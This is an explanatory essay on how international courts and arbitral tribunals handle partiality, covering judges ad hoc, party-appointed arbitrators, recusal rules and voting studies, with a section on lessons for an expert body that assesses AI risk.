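# Judges ad hoc, party-appointed arbitrators and recusal: how international tribunals handle partiality, and what an AI risk assessment body could borrow

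## Why international tribunals accept judges with ties to a party

International tribunals apply law to settle disputes between states, or between a state and a foreign company. Some are standing courts, such as the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. Others are arbitral tribunals, which the parties set up for one dispute and which dissolve after issuing a decision, called an award. In both, the parties often help choose who decides. A state appearing before the International Court may pick a judge for the case, called a judge ad hoc, if the court has no judge of its nationality. In arbitration, each side usually appoints one member of the tribunal. Rules on disclosure, withdrawal and removal are supposed to limit the resulting partiality. A body of experts that judges how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems are would face a similar problem, since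 many of the people who know most about those systems work for governments or companies with a stake in the answer.

### The maxim and the need for consent

Letting a party choose its judge is hard to reconcile with one of the oldest rules of procedure, that nobody should be judge in their own case (*nemo iudex in causa sua*). A Roman imperial decree laid down the rule in 376. The English jurist Edward Coke applied it in Bonham's Case in 1610, ruling that the College of Physicians could not judge a case to which it was a party. *The Nemo iudex in causa sua principle before the international tribunals* treats the maxim as a general principle of law that governs international tribunals as much as domestic ones.

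The people who ran the early international courts worried about the partiality of judges in cases involving their own countries, even though a British judge in a case involving Britain is not a party to it. *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Schwebel, 1999) quotes a 1927 report by a committee of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The committee considered "the representation of the litigants in the constitution of the tribunal" the fundamental problem of all such courts, and said that no influence on a judge was stronger than allegiance to a homeland.

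States tolerate judges with ties to a party because international courts depend on consent. An international court can normally hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed, either for the dispute at hand or beforehand in a treaty, whereas a citizen sued by a neighbour must answer in court. A government deciding whether to agree weighs the risk of losing against leaving the dispute unsettled, and it is more willing to take that risk if it helped choose the judges.

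Some of the jurists who drafted the Permanent Court's statute in 1920 argued that the public in a litigating state would not accept a ruling from a court on which their country had no representative (Suh, 1969, *Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts*). The drafters conceded in their report that logic favoured having national judges abstain. They kept them anyway, partly because these judges could explain their state's arguments and help word a judgment to avoid needless offence, and partly because states cared so much about having one of their own on the bench.

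That was a forecast by people trying to found a court, and later events only partly support it. In a 1928 case, Greece and Turkey both waived the right to name a judge because, on Suh's account, they were satisfied that neither had one on the bench. Perhaps states insist more on equality with their opponent than on having a representative. Jiménez de Aréchaga (1971), a judge of the International Court, derived the whole institution of the judge ad hoc from the equality of the parties.

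Turkey's earlier experience suggests the opposite. In 1925 Turkey and Britain disagreed over whether the Council of the League of Nations could fix the border between Turkey and Iraq without Turkish agreement. The Permanent Court advised that it could, and relied on the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit" to discount the votes of the two disputing states. Four of the ten judges came from countries that had recently fought alongside Turkey's enemies or helped them. The lawyer Valentin Jeutner, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (2019), argues that the Court's conduct led Turkey to stop taking part in the settlement of the dispute and to put off joining the League for almost ten years. Turkey had also lost on the substance, so it is hard to know how much of its reaction was due to who the judges were.

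### The Alabama and Alaska tribunals

Two disputes between Britain and the United States show how much depends on who sits alongside the parties' own choices.

During the American Civil War, British shipyards supplied commerce raiders to the Confederacy. The best known, the *Alabama*, captured more than sixty merchant ships. The United States demanded compensation, arguing that Britain had failed in its duties as a neutral, and in 1871 the two governments agreed to send the claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. The award, printed in The London Gazette on 16 September 1872, names them. Britain chose its Lord Chief Justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn. The United States chose Charles Francis Adams, who had protested about the ship as American minister in London during the war. The king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil each chose one member.

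The two governments' consent remained fragile even after the tribunal had met. The United States had added claims for the indirect costs of the raids. Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration* describes brinkmanship among counsel and arbitrators before the tribunal declared, with both governments' tacit agreement, that it would not consider these claims.

The Alaska dispute concerned an 1825 treaty between Britain and Russia. The United States had bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, and after gold was discovered in the Yukon, Canada, whose foreign affairs Britain still conducted, wanted a port on one of the inlets. The convention of January 1903, published with the award and the dissents in the United Nations' *The Alaska Boundary Case* (1903), provided for six "impartial jurists of repute", three from each side with no neutral member, all sworn to decide according to their true judgment.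 Decisions needed a majority of all six, and if the members could not reach a majority on some point, they had to report this to the two governments.

Britain appointed Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England, and two Canadians, Sir Louis Jetté and Allen Aylesworth. According to U.S. State Department (1903) correspondence, the American members were Elihu Root, the serving secretary of war; Henry Cabot Lodge, a serving senator; and George Turner, a former senator.

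| Tribunal | Decision | In favour of | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama*, 1872 | Britain liable for the *Alabama* | United States | 5–0 |
| | Britain liable for the *Florida* | United States | 4–1 |
| | Britain not liable for the *Shenandoah* before its call at Melbourne | Britain | 5–0 |
| | Britain liable for the *Shenandoah* from Melbourne on | United States | 3–2 |
| | Britain not liable for the *Retribution* | Britain | 3–2 |
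| | Britain not liable for the *Georgia* and four other ships | Britain | 5–0 |
| | No compensation for the cost of pursuing the raiders | Britain | 3–2 |
| | Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold | United States | 4–1 |
| Alaska, 1903 | Portland Channel runs north of Pearse and Wales Islands | Britain | 6–0 |
| | It then reaches the sea south of Sitklan and Kannaghunut Islands | United States | 4–2 |
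| | An unbroken American strip of coast runs round the heads of the inlets | United States | 4–2 |

In Geneva the two party appointees could not decide any claim by themselves. Cockburn, Britain's appointee, voted against Britain over the *Alabama*, giving separate reasons, and for Britain over the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*. Adams, the American appointee, joined the unanimous votes that rejected several of the American claims. All three outside members found against Britain on the *Florida*, so the result would have been the same without the party appointees. The *Shenandoah* vote was closer. A week after the award, The Spectator reported a rumour that the Brazilian member had sided with Cockburn; if so, the outside members split two to one and the decision followed their majority. Cockburn refused to assent to the award as a whole, but Britain paid it.

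The Alaska tribunal could deadlock more easily. If all six members had voted with their own side, the result would have been a tie, so every binding decision on a contested point required at least one member to vote against his side. The three Americans did so once, on the upper course of Portland Channel. Alverstone did so on all the other contested questions, and his vote alone turned a deadlock into an American win.

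Why Alverstone voted with the American members is harder to say, and his reasons may differ from one question to the next. His long opinion on the strip of coast reads like a judge's reasoning. He thought the treaty's use of the word "coast" was ambiguous, but he could find no passage in the negotiations of the 1820s in which Britain had claimed the heads of the inlets, and he acknowledged that strong arguments remained for the British view. His decision on the islands seems less judicial. He suggested that the channel might have had two mouths, and the award took the southern one, which gave Sitklan and Kannaghunut to the United States. Aylesworth wrote in his dissent that the American side had never proposed that line and that he had heard no member defend it. He called the result "a mere compromise dividing the field between the two contestants". Jetté found it unsupported by argument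 or authority, and observed that the two islands commanded the entrance to the channel.

Both Canadians declined to sign, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1903) reported. Much of the anger in Canada fell on Britain, which Canadians accused of sacrificing their interests to win American goodwill. Alverstone's vote decided the case, whereas on a bench with a neutral majority it would have been one among several, as Cockburn's was. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether he had followed the law against his own side or his government had quietly settled a quarrel.

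Negotiators had already recognized the danger of a tribunal with three members from each side. An Anglo-American treaty of 1897, which fell short of the required two-thirds in the US Senate, would have made such a tribunal's award final if five of the six members agreed. The Alaska award, at four to two, would not have met that standard. In 1907, as secretary of state, Root himself complained in instructions that Suh reproduces that arbitrators had very often behaved "as negotiators effecting settlements of the questions brought before them", and he asked for a permanent court of salaried judges with no other occupation.

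### Independence, impartiality and the appearance of bias

Root's complaint does not separate independence from impartiality, as lawyers do. A decision-maker is independent if they have no ties to a party, such as employment or money, and impartial if they have no bias for or against a party or an outcome. Root was not independent of the United States in 1903, because he was a member of its cabinet. His votes don't show whether he was also biased, because an honest reader of the 1825 treaty could have cast every one of them. Cockburn and Alverstone held high judicial office under the British Crown, yet each voted against Britain on an important issue.

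Rules can deal with ties more easily than with states of mind. The statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice barred members from exercising any political or administrative function, which would have excluded a serving secretary of war. It also barred them from any case in which they had earlier taken an active part, as counsel or "in any other capacity". That rule would probably have excluded Adams because of his wartime protests.

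A judge or arbitrator who sees such a problem can withdraw from the case, which is called recusal. If they stay, a party can formally request their removal, which is called a challenge. If the challenge succeeds, they are disqualified. The Alaska convention required impartial jurists and an oath, but gave neither government a way to object to the other's choices.

A challenger can rarely prove actual bias, because that requires evidence of what the judge was thinking. English courts therefore came to ask about appearances. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, was disqualified because he had ruled for a canal company while owning shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the clerk who advised the magistrates in a dangerous-driving case belonged to the law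 firm that was suing the driver over the same accident. The High Court quashed the conviction on the appearance of bias alone, in the case that gave rise to the saying that justice must be seen to be done.

Arbitration has a version of this test, called "justifiable doubts", under which an arbitrator can be removed if a reasonable and informed outsider would doubt their impartiality. A challenger has to prove a fact, such as a shareholding or a past job, and argue that it would raise such doubts. The drawbacks are that some arbitrators who would have judged fairly are removed, and that a party who fears losing can try a challenge as a tactic. The test is also hard to reconcile with party appointment. Many reasonable outsiders would doubt an arbitrator whom one side had picked for the case, so tribunals that allow such appointments cannot treat the appointment itself as a ground for removal.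 They require a further reason for doubt, and much of the case law is about how strong that reason must be.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI risk assessment body is a group of experts that assesses how dangerous an AI system or class of systems is. Its findings may be only advisory, as with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, or they may have legal effect. A few companies in even fewer countries build the most capable systems, hold much of the test data, and employ many of the people who can interpret it. These companies also have a stake in the result, because a finding of danger can delay a product and a finding of safety can embarrass a rival that called for restrictions. If the body excludes everyone with a tie, it may lack the knowledge to do its work, and a government that distrusts it can withhold experts and evidence. If it includes them, they help judge their own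 case. How strictly the rule against this should apply depends on what effect the body's findings have. Jeutner objected to the 1925 opinion on the ground that the rule protects judicial proceedings and makes no sense in a political council, where those affected by a decision must be able to vote. An advisory panel falls somewhere between a court and a council, and the case for treating its members as judges grows stronger as its findings come closer to keeping a system off the market.

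## The judge ad hoc at the International Court of Justice

In June and July 1920 the ten members of the League of Nations' Advisory Committee of Jurists met in The Hague to draft the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice. They had to decide what to do when a judge's own country came before the court. They could remove the judge from the case, keep the judge on the bench, or keep the judge and let the other side add one of its own.

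### Why the drafters added judges

Removal fitted best with the rule against judging one's own case, and the committee discussed it at length, but in practice it would have affected states unequally. The great powers could expect to have a judge on the court nearly all the time, because candidates needed the votes of the League's Council, where those powers held permanent seats. Under a rule of removal, they would have lost a judge in almost every case they fought, while small states, which seldom had a judge, would rarely have lost one. The great powers could also have stayed out of the court, which would have made it much less useful to everyone else.

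They were right to expect a lasting place. According to a handbook by the registry of the International Court of Justice (2019), the present Court has nearly always included a national of each permanent member of the UN Security Council. The only exceptions up to 2018 were China between 1967 and 1984 and Britain from 2018. Russia became another exception in 2024.

Keeping national judges on the court without a counterweight would have suited mainly the great powers. Lord Phillimore, the British jurist on the committee, argued that an additional judge would keep the parties equal. Baron Descamps of Belgium, who chaired it, thought the arrangement would give small states representation. Bernard Loder of the Netherlands, who became the court's first president, objected that judges chosen by a party belonged in arbitration, not in a standing court. Donoghue (2022) reviewed these arguments in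 *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue*, while she was president of the International Court, and concluded that the confidence of states became the main reason for adding a judge. Elihu Root, who had sat on the Alaska tribunal, wanted each state to know that it had "at least one person upon the Court who is able to understand them".

The compromise was a little awkward because the committee denied in its report that elected judges would favour their own countries. If they would not, the opposing state had no bias to offset by appointing a judge of its own. The argument from confidence avoids this difficulty because it depends only on suspicion of bias, which a government may feel whether or not the judge is biased.

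The drafters of the new Court's statute kept the rule in 1945 for the same reason. An Inter-Allied Committee, which met in 1943 and 1944 to consider the future of the Permanent Court, had reported that "countries will not in fact feel full confidence in the decision of the Court" if it had no judge of their nationality, particularly if the opponent had one. The rule also had the practical advantage that states had already accepted and used it. States now appoint judges ad hoc routinely, although some delegates to the UN General Assembly's legal committee predicted in the early 1970s that the institution would disappear once international courts were better established.

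### Article 31, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 31(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a judge who is a national of a party may stay on the case. If only one party has such a judge, paragraph 2 lets any other party choose a person to sit, "preferably" someone the national groups of the Permanent Court of Arbitration have nominated for election to the Court. If no party has a judge of its nationality, paragraph 3 lets each of them choose one. The Court has fifteen members, so the size of a full bench varies as follows.

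| Which parties have a national among the fifteen members? | Judges ad hoc | Full bench |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 15 |
| One | One | 16 |
| Neither | Two | 17 |
| Neither, and neither chooses a judge ad hoc | None | 15 |

Illness, vacancies and recusals often reduce these numbers. The quorum is nine, and judges ad hoc do not count towards it. A case with three or more parties, each with a separate interest, could in theory have more than seventeen judges.

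Choosing a judge ad hoc is optional. Pakistan did not choose one when the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, although the Court had no Pakistani member. A state may also offer to go without one if its opponent does the same.

A state also does not have to choose one of its own nationals as judge ad hoc. The Permanent Court's rules required a national until 1936, which is why early writers also called these judges "national judges". The ban on two members of the same nationality does not apply to judges ad hoc, so several judges from one country can sit in the same case. When Cambodia and Thailand returned to the Court over the temple of Preah Vihear, each chose a French judge ad hoc. The Court already had a French member, so three French judges sat in the case.

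Paragraph 4 applies the rule to chambers, the smaller panels that the Court can form at the parties' request. In a chamber, the judges with ties to a party replace other members. The chamber that drew the maritime boundary between Canada and the United States in the Gulf of Maine had four members of the Court, one of them American, and a judge ad hoc chosen by Canada. Two of its five judges therefore had a tie to a party, the same share as on the *Alabama* tribunal. In a two-party case before the full Court, at most two of up to seventeen judges have such a tie, so a vote along national lines matters less.

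Under paragraph 5, several parties "in the same interest" count as one. Without this limit, each member of a coalition could appoint its own judge. The Court treated Ethiopia and Liberia as a single party when they sued South Africa over South West Africa, and did the same with Denmark and the Netherlands in their dispute with West Germany over the North Sea continental shelf. If one member of the group already has a national on the bench, the others cannot appoint a judge ad hoc. West Germany could not appoint one in its 1970s case against Iceland, because Britain was suing Iceland over the same fishing limits and the Court had a British judge.

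The Court has not always explained how it applies the test. Brower and Lando (2020), in *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, point to the cases Yugoslavia brought against NATO members over the 1999 bombing. In 2004 the Court did not let the respondents' judges ad hoc sit because the bench already included British, Dutch and French judges, but it did not explain why it considered those judges enough.

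Under paragraph 6, judges ad hoc serve on "terms of complete equality" with their colleagues and must meet some of the same conditions as elected judges. They need the same qualifications, must make the same declaration of impartiality, and may not sit in a case in which they have already played a part. Paragraph 6 omits the provisions that forbid elected members to have any other professional occupation or to act as counsel in any case, so a judge ad hoc can keep a university chair or a law practice.

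### Safeguards around the appointment

The International Court of Justice's *Rules of Court* (1978) set out the procedure. A state on either side of a case must normally name its judge ad hoc at least two months before the defending state's main written pleading is due. The Court sends the name to the opponent, which may object, and the judges decide any dispute. If the Court's president is a national of a party, another judge presides over that case, but the president still sits and votes.

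The right to a judge ad hoc can also arise or end during a case. When a judge of a party's nationality leaves the Court or cannot sit, that party may choose a judge ad hoc. When the reason for having a judge ad hoc ends, that judge leaves the bench.

Each judge ad hoc must declare at a public sitting in each new case that they will act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously". The United Nations pays them a daily rate set by the General Assembly, so the appointing state cannot use the fee to reward or punish a vote. States can still choose the same person again. By the end of 2018, the French jurist Gilbert Guillaume, a former president of the Court, had served as judge ad hoc ten times for different states.

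Judges ad hoc may go on practising law, so a lawyer could plead before the Court's members in one case and deliberate with them in another. To address this, the Court issued Practice Direction VII in 2002. In it, the Court asks states not to choose anyone who is acting as agent, counsel or advocate in another case before the Court, or who has done so in the three years before the nomination. It also asks them not to hire a sitting judge ad hoc as counsel in another case. The direction is only advisory ("should refrain") and covers only work before the International Court. It does not cover a person who has spent years advising the appointing government or representing it before other tribunals, though the general rules on recusal may apply.

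### Advisory opinions

The UN General Assembly, the Security Council and some other UN bodies can ask the Court for a non-binding legal opinion. Such a request has no parties, so a state with a stake in the answer has no automatic right to choose a judge ad hoc. The Court's rules allow one only if the request concerns a legal question "actually pending between two or more States".

In 1970 the Security Council asked the Court what legal consequences followed from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia after the United Nations had ended its mandate to govern the territory. South Africa asked to choose a judge ad hoc, and in January 1971 the Court refused by ten votes to five. The majority thought that the Council wanted advice on the effects of its own decisions, and that South Africa's disagreement with the United Nations was not a dispute between states. That view was narrow, because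 no state had more to lose from the opinion, and other governments argued against South Africa before the Court much as opponents would have.

Four years later the Court allowed a judge ad hoc in an advisory case for the first time. The General Assembly had asked about the legal status of Western Sahara before Spain colonized it, and both Morocco and Mauritania wanted to choose a judge. The Court, which had a Spanish member, found that Morocco appeared to have had a legal dispute with Spain over the territory when the Assembly made its request, and that Mauritania had not. It therefore allowed only Morocco to choose a judge, and Morocco chose Alphonse Boni, the president of Ivory Coast's supreme court. In advisory cases, the right to choose a judge ad hoc depends on whether a state already has a legal dispute with another state, however large its stake in the answer.

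### What a judge ad hoc is supposed to do

One party chooses a judge ad hoc, who must then be as impartial as the other judges. The best-known attempt to reconcile party appointment with impartiality is Elihu Lauterpacht's *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1993). Bosnia and Herzegovina had chosen Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer, for its genocide case against Yugoslavia, and he discusses the position of the judge ad hoc before turning to jurisdiction or evidence.

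Lauterpacht accepted that a judge ad hoc must be impartial but thought the role also carried a "special obligation". The judge should try to ensure, as far as is reasonable, that the other judges have fully appreciated every relevant argument in favour of the appointing party, and should reflect those arguments, without necessarily accepting them, in any separate opinion. His opinion illustrates this. Bosnia complained that a UN arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia was leaving it unable to defend itself against genocide. The Court's order did nothing about the embargo, but Lauterpacht examined the complaint at length and suggested that the Security Council's resolution might conflict with the prohibition of genocide.

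Lauterpacht's father, Hersch, who later became a judge of the International Court, had taken a much harsher view. In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), he criticized the institution as out of keeping with the impartiality that a court requires. The son's account only partly answers this criticism. Every judge has to understand both sides' arguments, so a special duty towards one side is either redundant or an admission that the judge will pay that side more attention. But judges miss things, and in a case with fifteen judges and thousands of pages of evidence, it is useful to have one who knows a party's case thoroughly, provided that the other party has one too.

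Donoghue defended the role in similar terms. If the judges start to think that one exhibit proves a state's point, a judge ad hoc may remind them of another that suggests the opposite. She also thought that judges ad hoc who constantly argue for the state that appointed them lose their colleagues' trust, and she quoted an earlier president, Rosalyn Higgins, as saying that the best of them are not "an extra advocate for the team". On this view, a reliable vote is worth little to a state because it is only one of sixteen or seventeen.

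None of this removes the problem of selection, because a government picks somebody whose writings and career it has studied. Nicolas Valticos, a Greek jurist who served as a judge ad hoc, wrote that such judges accept appointment only if they broadly share the government's views. A judge ad hoc can therefore vote for the appointing state in good faith, and even a sincere declaration of impartiality does not make the choice of that judge neutral.

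States have become much less likely to choose their own nationals as judges ad hoc. In cases that began between 1946 and 1955, over 80 per cent of judges ad hoc were nationals of the state that chose them. For cases that began between 2012 and 2021, Donoghue put the figure at 18 per cent. States now tend to look for people who know the Court or the subject of the dispute, and whom the Court's members are likely to find credible.

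Brower and Lando based a broader defence of judges ad hoc on such changes. States increasingly choose former members of the Court as judges ad hoc, and several judges ad hoc have later won election to it. Abdulqawi Yusuf and Mohamed Bennouna, for example, were each elected within three years of the end of a case in which they had sat ad hoc. Brower and Lando concluded that judges ad hoc now make the Court as a whole seem more impartial, which is roughly what the founders wanted from them.

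That conclusion concerns the Court's appearance, so it does not fully answer Hersch Lauterpacht's objection. The careers can also be read in more than one way, because a person who hopes for election has a reason to seem fair to many governments but also a reason not to annoy the one that may nominate or support them. Brower and Lando acknowledged in a note that repeated appointments might create an appearance of bias, as parties to investment arbitrations have argued. Brower was a judge ad hoc at the time and Lando was a legal officer at the Court, so they knew the institution well and were perhaps attached to it.

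*The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation* (2021), a chapter in a book edited by Eric De Brabandere, compared the official reasons for having judges ad hoc with how often states appoint them, who they are and what they do on the bench. It found "only limited support" for these reasons, which drafters and judges have repeated since 1920. Judges ad hoc seem to act as intermediaries between the Court and the state less than people have assumed, and the claim that they help the bench understand the parties' arguments was, according to the chapter, not entirely persuasive. The chapter left open whether they make states trust the Court more, because nobody had shown this empirically. It called the institution a historical anomaly that litigating states still value, perhaps for symbolic reasons.

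The decline in nationals weakens part of the original argument for judges ad hoc. Mineichiro Adatci, the Japanese member of the 1920 committee, had hoped that these judges would explain the Court's decisions to their countrymen, which a foreign professor or a retired member of the Court is not well placed to do. The claim about deliberations is harder to test. The judges deliberate in secret, and the minutes record the results of votes but not who said what. Researchers can count appointments and read separate opinions, but they cannot see whether a remark about a neglected exhibit changed anyone's mind. The evidence for that comes mainly from people such as Donoghue, who took part in the deliberations but also had reasons to think well of the Court.

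### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa brought a case against Israel in December 2023, alleging that Israel's conduct in Gaza violated the Genocide Convention. The Court had no judge from either country at the time, so each state chose a judge ad hoc. Both chose one of their own nationals, against the recent trend. South Africa picked Dikgang Moseneke, its former deputy chief justice, and Israel picked Aharon Barak, a former president of its supreme court and a Holocaust survivor.

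On 26 January 2024 the Court ordered six provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. Israel had asked it to order none. Moseneke voted for all six. Barak voted for two, which required Israel to prevent and punish incitement to genocide and to enable the delivery of humanitarian aid. Both passed by sixteen votes to one. He voted against the other four, which required Israel to prevent genocidal acts, to ensure that its military committed none, to preserve evidence and to report to the Court. Those four passed by fifteen votes to two.

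Only Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, an elected judge with no tie of nationality or appointment to either side, voted against every measure. Barak, Israel's own choice, was thus less favourable to its position than a judge it had no part in selecting. His separate opinion comes fairly close to what Elihu Lauterpacht had described. In it, he explained why he thought the evidence did not make genocidal intent plausible, and said he voted for two measures in the hope of reducing inflammatory speech and easing civilian suffering. He also drew on his childhood in a Lithuanian ghetto and his years of judging Israeli military conduct, experience that nobody else on the bench had.

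Barak's votes did not change any outcome. The two measures he supported would have passed without him, and the four he opposed passed easily. His later votes followed a similar pattern. In March 2024 he joined a unanimous order on aid, and in May he voted in the minority against the order concerning Israel's offensive in Rafah.

On 6 February 2024 Dire Tladi, a South African, joined the Court as an elected member. South Africa now had a national judge, so Moseneke left the bench and the maximum number of judges fell to sixteen. South Africa did not choose Tladi for this case, and a nine-year term gives an elected judge more distance from any one dispute, but the Court still counted him as South Africa's equivalent of Barak. Barak resigned in June 2024 for personal reasons, and Israel chose the law professor Ron Shapira to replace him.

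### Russia's judge ad hoc in Allegations of Genocide

The same change of membership had the opposite effect for Russia. Ukraine had sued it in February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began, over Russia's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment* (2024) of 2 February allowed part of the case to continue, including Ukraine's request for a declaration that it had committed no genocide. Sixteen judges took part. Fifteen were the Court's members, including its Russian vice-president, Kirill Gevorgian, and the sixteenth was Yves Daudet, a French professor whom Ukraine had chosen. Gevorgian's term ended three days later, which left Russia without a judge of its nationality on the Court, so it chose Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian international lawyer, as its judge ad hoc.

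On 5 December 2025 the Court admitted eight Russian counter-claims by eleven votes to four. *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case* (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, 2026) noted that the decision extended the proceedings into 2027. Of the two judges ad hoc, Tuzmukhamedov voted to admit the counter-claims and Daudet voted against. The elected members alone voted ten to three in favour, so the judges ad hoc did not affect the result. Thirteen of the fifteen elected members took part, so the bench had fifteen judges instead of the possible seventeen.

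Tuzmukhamedov had not yet made the public declaration of impartiality in this case. Judges usually make it when a hearing opens, but the Court had dealt with the counter-claims in writing. Miłosz Gapsa's EJIL: Talk! post, *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc*, argued that this broke the Court's own law, because the statute requires the declaration in open court before a judge takes up any duties. Tuzmukhamedov had made one in another case between the same two states, but the rules have required a separate declaration for each case since 1978. Gapsa accepted that judges who have not made the declaration may attend preparatory discussions, and that the Court takes routine decisions, such as setting deadlines, without judges ad hoc, but admitting counter-claims is neither preparatory nor routine.

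Gapsa first thought the only precedent was a pair of cases from the 1970s over French nuclear tests, in which Australia and New Zealand had chosen the same judge and the Court accepted one declaration for both. A reader then supplied several more. As Italy's judge ad hoc, Giorgio Gaja took part in orders in 2010 and 2011 before making the declaration, and judges ad hoc did the same in 2013 and 2022. The 2010 order also concerned a counter-claim, by Italy against Germany, and Gaja voted with the majority to reject it. Gapsa conceded that the Russian case was not unique but still thought the practice contrary to the statute. The precedents are few and unexplained, and they do little to justify the practice when the statute uses the word "before".

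Another reader, Quazi Omar Foysal, offered a better defence. Had the Court excluded Tuzmukhamedov, Ukraine's judge would have deliberated without a counterpart, which is the inequality that judges ad hoc exist to prevent. A hearing held only for the declaration would also take up time at a busy court. But the Court could have had both equality and the declaration. It had held special sittings for declarations before, including for Abdul Koroma as a judge ad hoc, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea swears in its judges ad hoc before they begin deliberating.

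## How national and ad hoc judges have voted

The judges deliberate in secret, but since 1978 the International Court's rules have required each judgment to name the judges in the majority. For earlier cases, researchers have to use the separate opinions to work out how each judge voted, which leaves gaps because dissenting judges did not have to write one.

### How often they vote for their own side

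William Samore made one of the first counts of how national and ad hoc judges voted in 1956, covering 42 contentious cases and 13 advisory opinions of the International Court and its predecessor (Chang, 2017, *Birds of a Feather*). Judges ad hoc voted for the state that had appointed them about 90 per cent of the time, and national judges voted for their own state 69 per cent of the time. No judge ad hoc had dissented from a judgment in favour of the appointing state, while national judges had twice dissented from judgments in favour of their own state.

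Suh extended the count to August 1967, by which time national and ad hoc judges had cast 203 votes. Judges ad hoc supported their own side in 108 of 119 votes, or 91 per cent, and national judges in about 70 per cent of theirs. Suh did not think these figures proved the system incompatible with justice. Sir Arnold McNair, for example, dissented four times when the majority ruled against Britain, yet lawyers still widely regarded him as independent. Suh had a lower opinion of most judges ad hoc. Colombia's appointee in its asylum dispute with Peru, J. J. Caicedo Castilla, cast five dissenting votes, gave no written reasons for two of them, and elsewhere relied a good deal on political arguments.

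Smith's *"Judicial Nationalism" in International Law* (2004) examined nearly all the contentious cases the International Court had heard by 2000. His results were almost the same as Suh's, at 89 per cent for judges ad hoc and 70 per cent for national judges. Smith nevertheless concluded that national bias had never been as strong as critics alleged and was weakening further. He argued that a judge may vote for the home state after an impartial reading of the law, so a high percentage does not by itself show bias.

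Testing that argument requires knowing how judges with no tie to either state voted in the same cases. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, made this comparison for 76 cases between 1946 and March 2004. They classed each judge as voting for the applicant (the state that brings the case) or the respondent (the state that defends it), rather than counting every question separately. A dissent arguing that the majority had given the applicant too little counted as a vote for the applicant. Their main table, reproduced in Kirchmair (2022), *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community Interest*, shows that "party judges" (national judges and judges ad hoc together) voted for their own side 143 times out of 160. Other judges voted for each side about half the time.

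Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, applied much the same method to 2005 to 2016. They found 18 cases in which the judges had voted on the substance, with a total of 270 votes. Party judges supported their own side in 31 of their 35 votes.

| Study | Period | Judges ad hoc for their own side | National judges for their own side | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
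| Suh | 1922–1967 | 91% | 70% | 82% |
| Smith | to 2000 | 89% | 70% | 80% |
| Posner and de Figueiredo | 1946–2004 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Ma and Guo | 2005–2016 | 88% | 2 of 2 votes | 89% |

The figures for national judges vary, while those for judges ad hoc hardly do. This may be because of how votes are counted. If a national judge votes against the home state on a minor question but for it on the question that decides the case, the percentage of support for home states falls in a count of separate votes but not in a count of whole cases. It is therefore unclear whether elected judges are much more independent of their own states than judges ad hoc are of the states that chose them.

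Smith's claim that the bias is weakening has not held up well for judges ad hoc. They continued to vote for the state that appointed them close to 90 per cent of the time, even as states increasingly appointed foreigners. Smith may be right that nationality is a crude guide to how a judge will vote, but if so, being chosen by a state for the case seems to matter more than nationality.

Ma and Guo found four judges ad hoc who voted against the states that had appointed them: Gilbert Guillaume against France in 2008, Jean-Pierre Cot against Ukraine in 2009, Mohammed Bedjaoui against Nicaragua in 2012 and Yves Daudet against Burkina Faso in 2013. In all four cases the bench was unanimous on the claims that Ma and Guo treated as decisive. Whenever the judges divided on those claims, every party judge supported the expected side. Whether even these four votes went against the appointing states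 depends on how one codes the cases. Romania and Ukraine had both asked for a maritime boundary in the Black Sea, and the Court drew one between their rival lines, so Cot's vote was not plainly against Ukraine.

### What a vote for the home state proves

Smith's objection is strongest against a simple percentage, because an honest judge will usually vote for their own state if it brings only good cases. But the judges without ties heard the same arguments and supported each side about half the time. Thomas Hensley had already made this kind of comparison in 1968, for the years 1946 to 1964. According to Chang, Hensley found that the two groups of party judges differed from their colleagues by 22 and 44 percentage points, and that the bias was much stronger among judges ad hoc.

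In 17 of Ma and Guo's 18 cases, both states had a judge on the bench, and in 13 of those the two judges voted for opposite sides. If each case had one correct answer, then in all 13 cases one of the two judges was wrong. Many cases have no obvious answer, and reasonable judges can disagree, but unbiased judges would not keep splitting according to which party they were linked to.

A second difficulty is that the cases are not a random sample of disputes. Posner and de Figueiredo acknowledged in the working paper that preceded their article, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), that states may settle the disputes in which the law is clear. The Court would then see mainly the hard ones, where judges have more room to follow their sympathies. To keep unusual cases from distorting the results, they used case fixed effects, which compare judges only with others who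 sat in the same case, so that the strength of each side's claim is the same for everyone compared. The preference for the home state remained about as strong.

However, this method cannot account for the disputes that states settled. If those had been litigated, party judges might have voted against their own side more often, as they did in Ma and Guo's unanimous rulings. The 90 per cent figure covers only disputes that reached a judgment, so it cannot be used to predict how party judges would vote if the law were plainly against their state.

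Selection is harder to account for, because a government can choose a judge who already agrees with it. For elected judges, Posner and de Figueiredo partly controlled for personal outlook by comparing each judge's votes in cases with and without the home state as a party. They again estimated about a 90 per cent probability of a vote for the home state. But this comparison requires at least two votes by the same judge, so they had to drop judges who had voted only once, most of whom were judges ad hoc. No statistical method can separate loyalty from prior agreement in a judge who sits in only one case.

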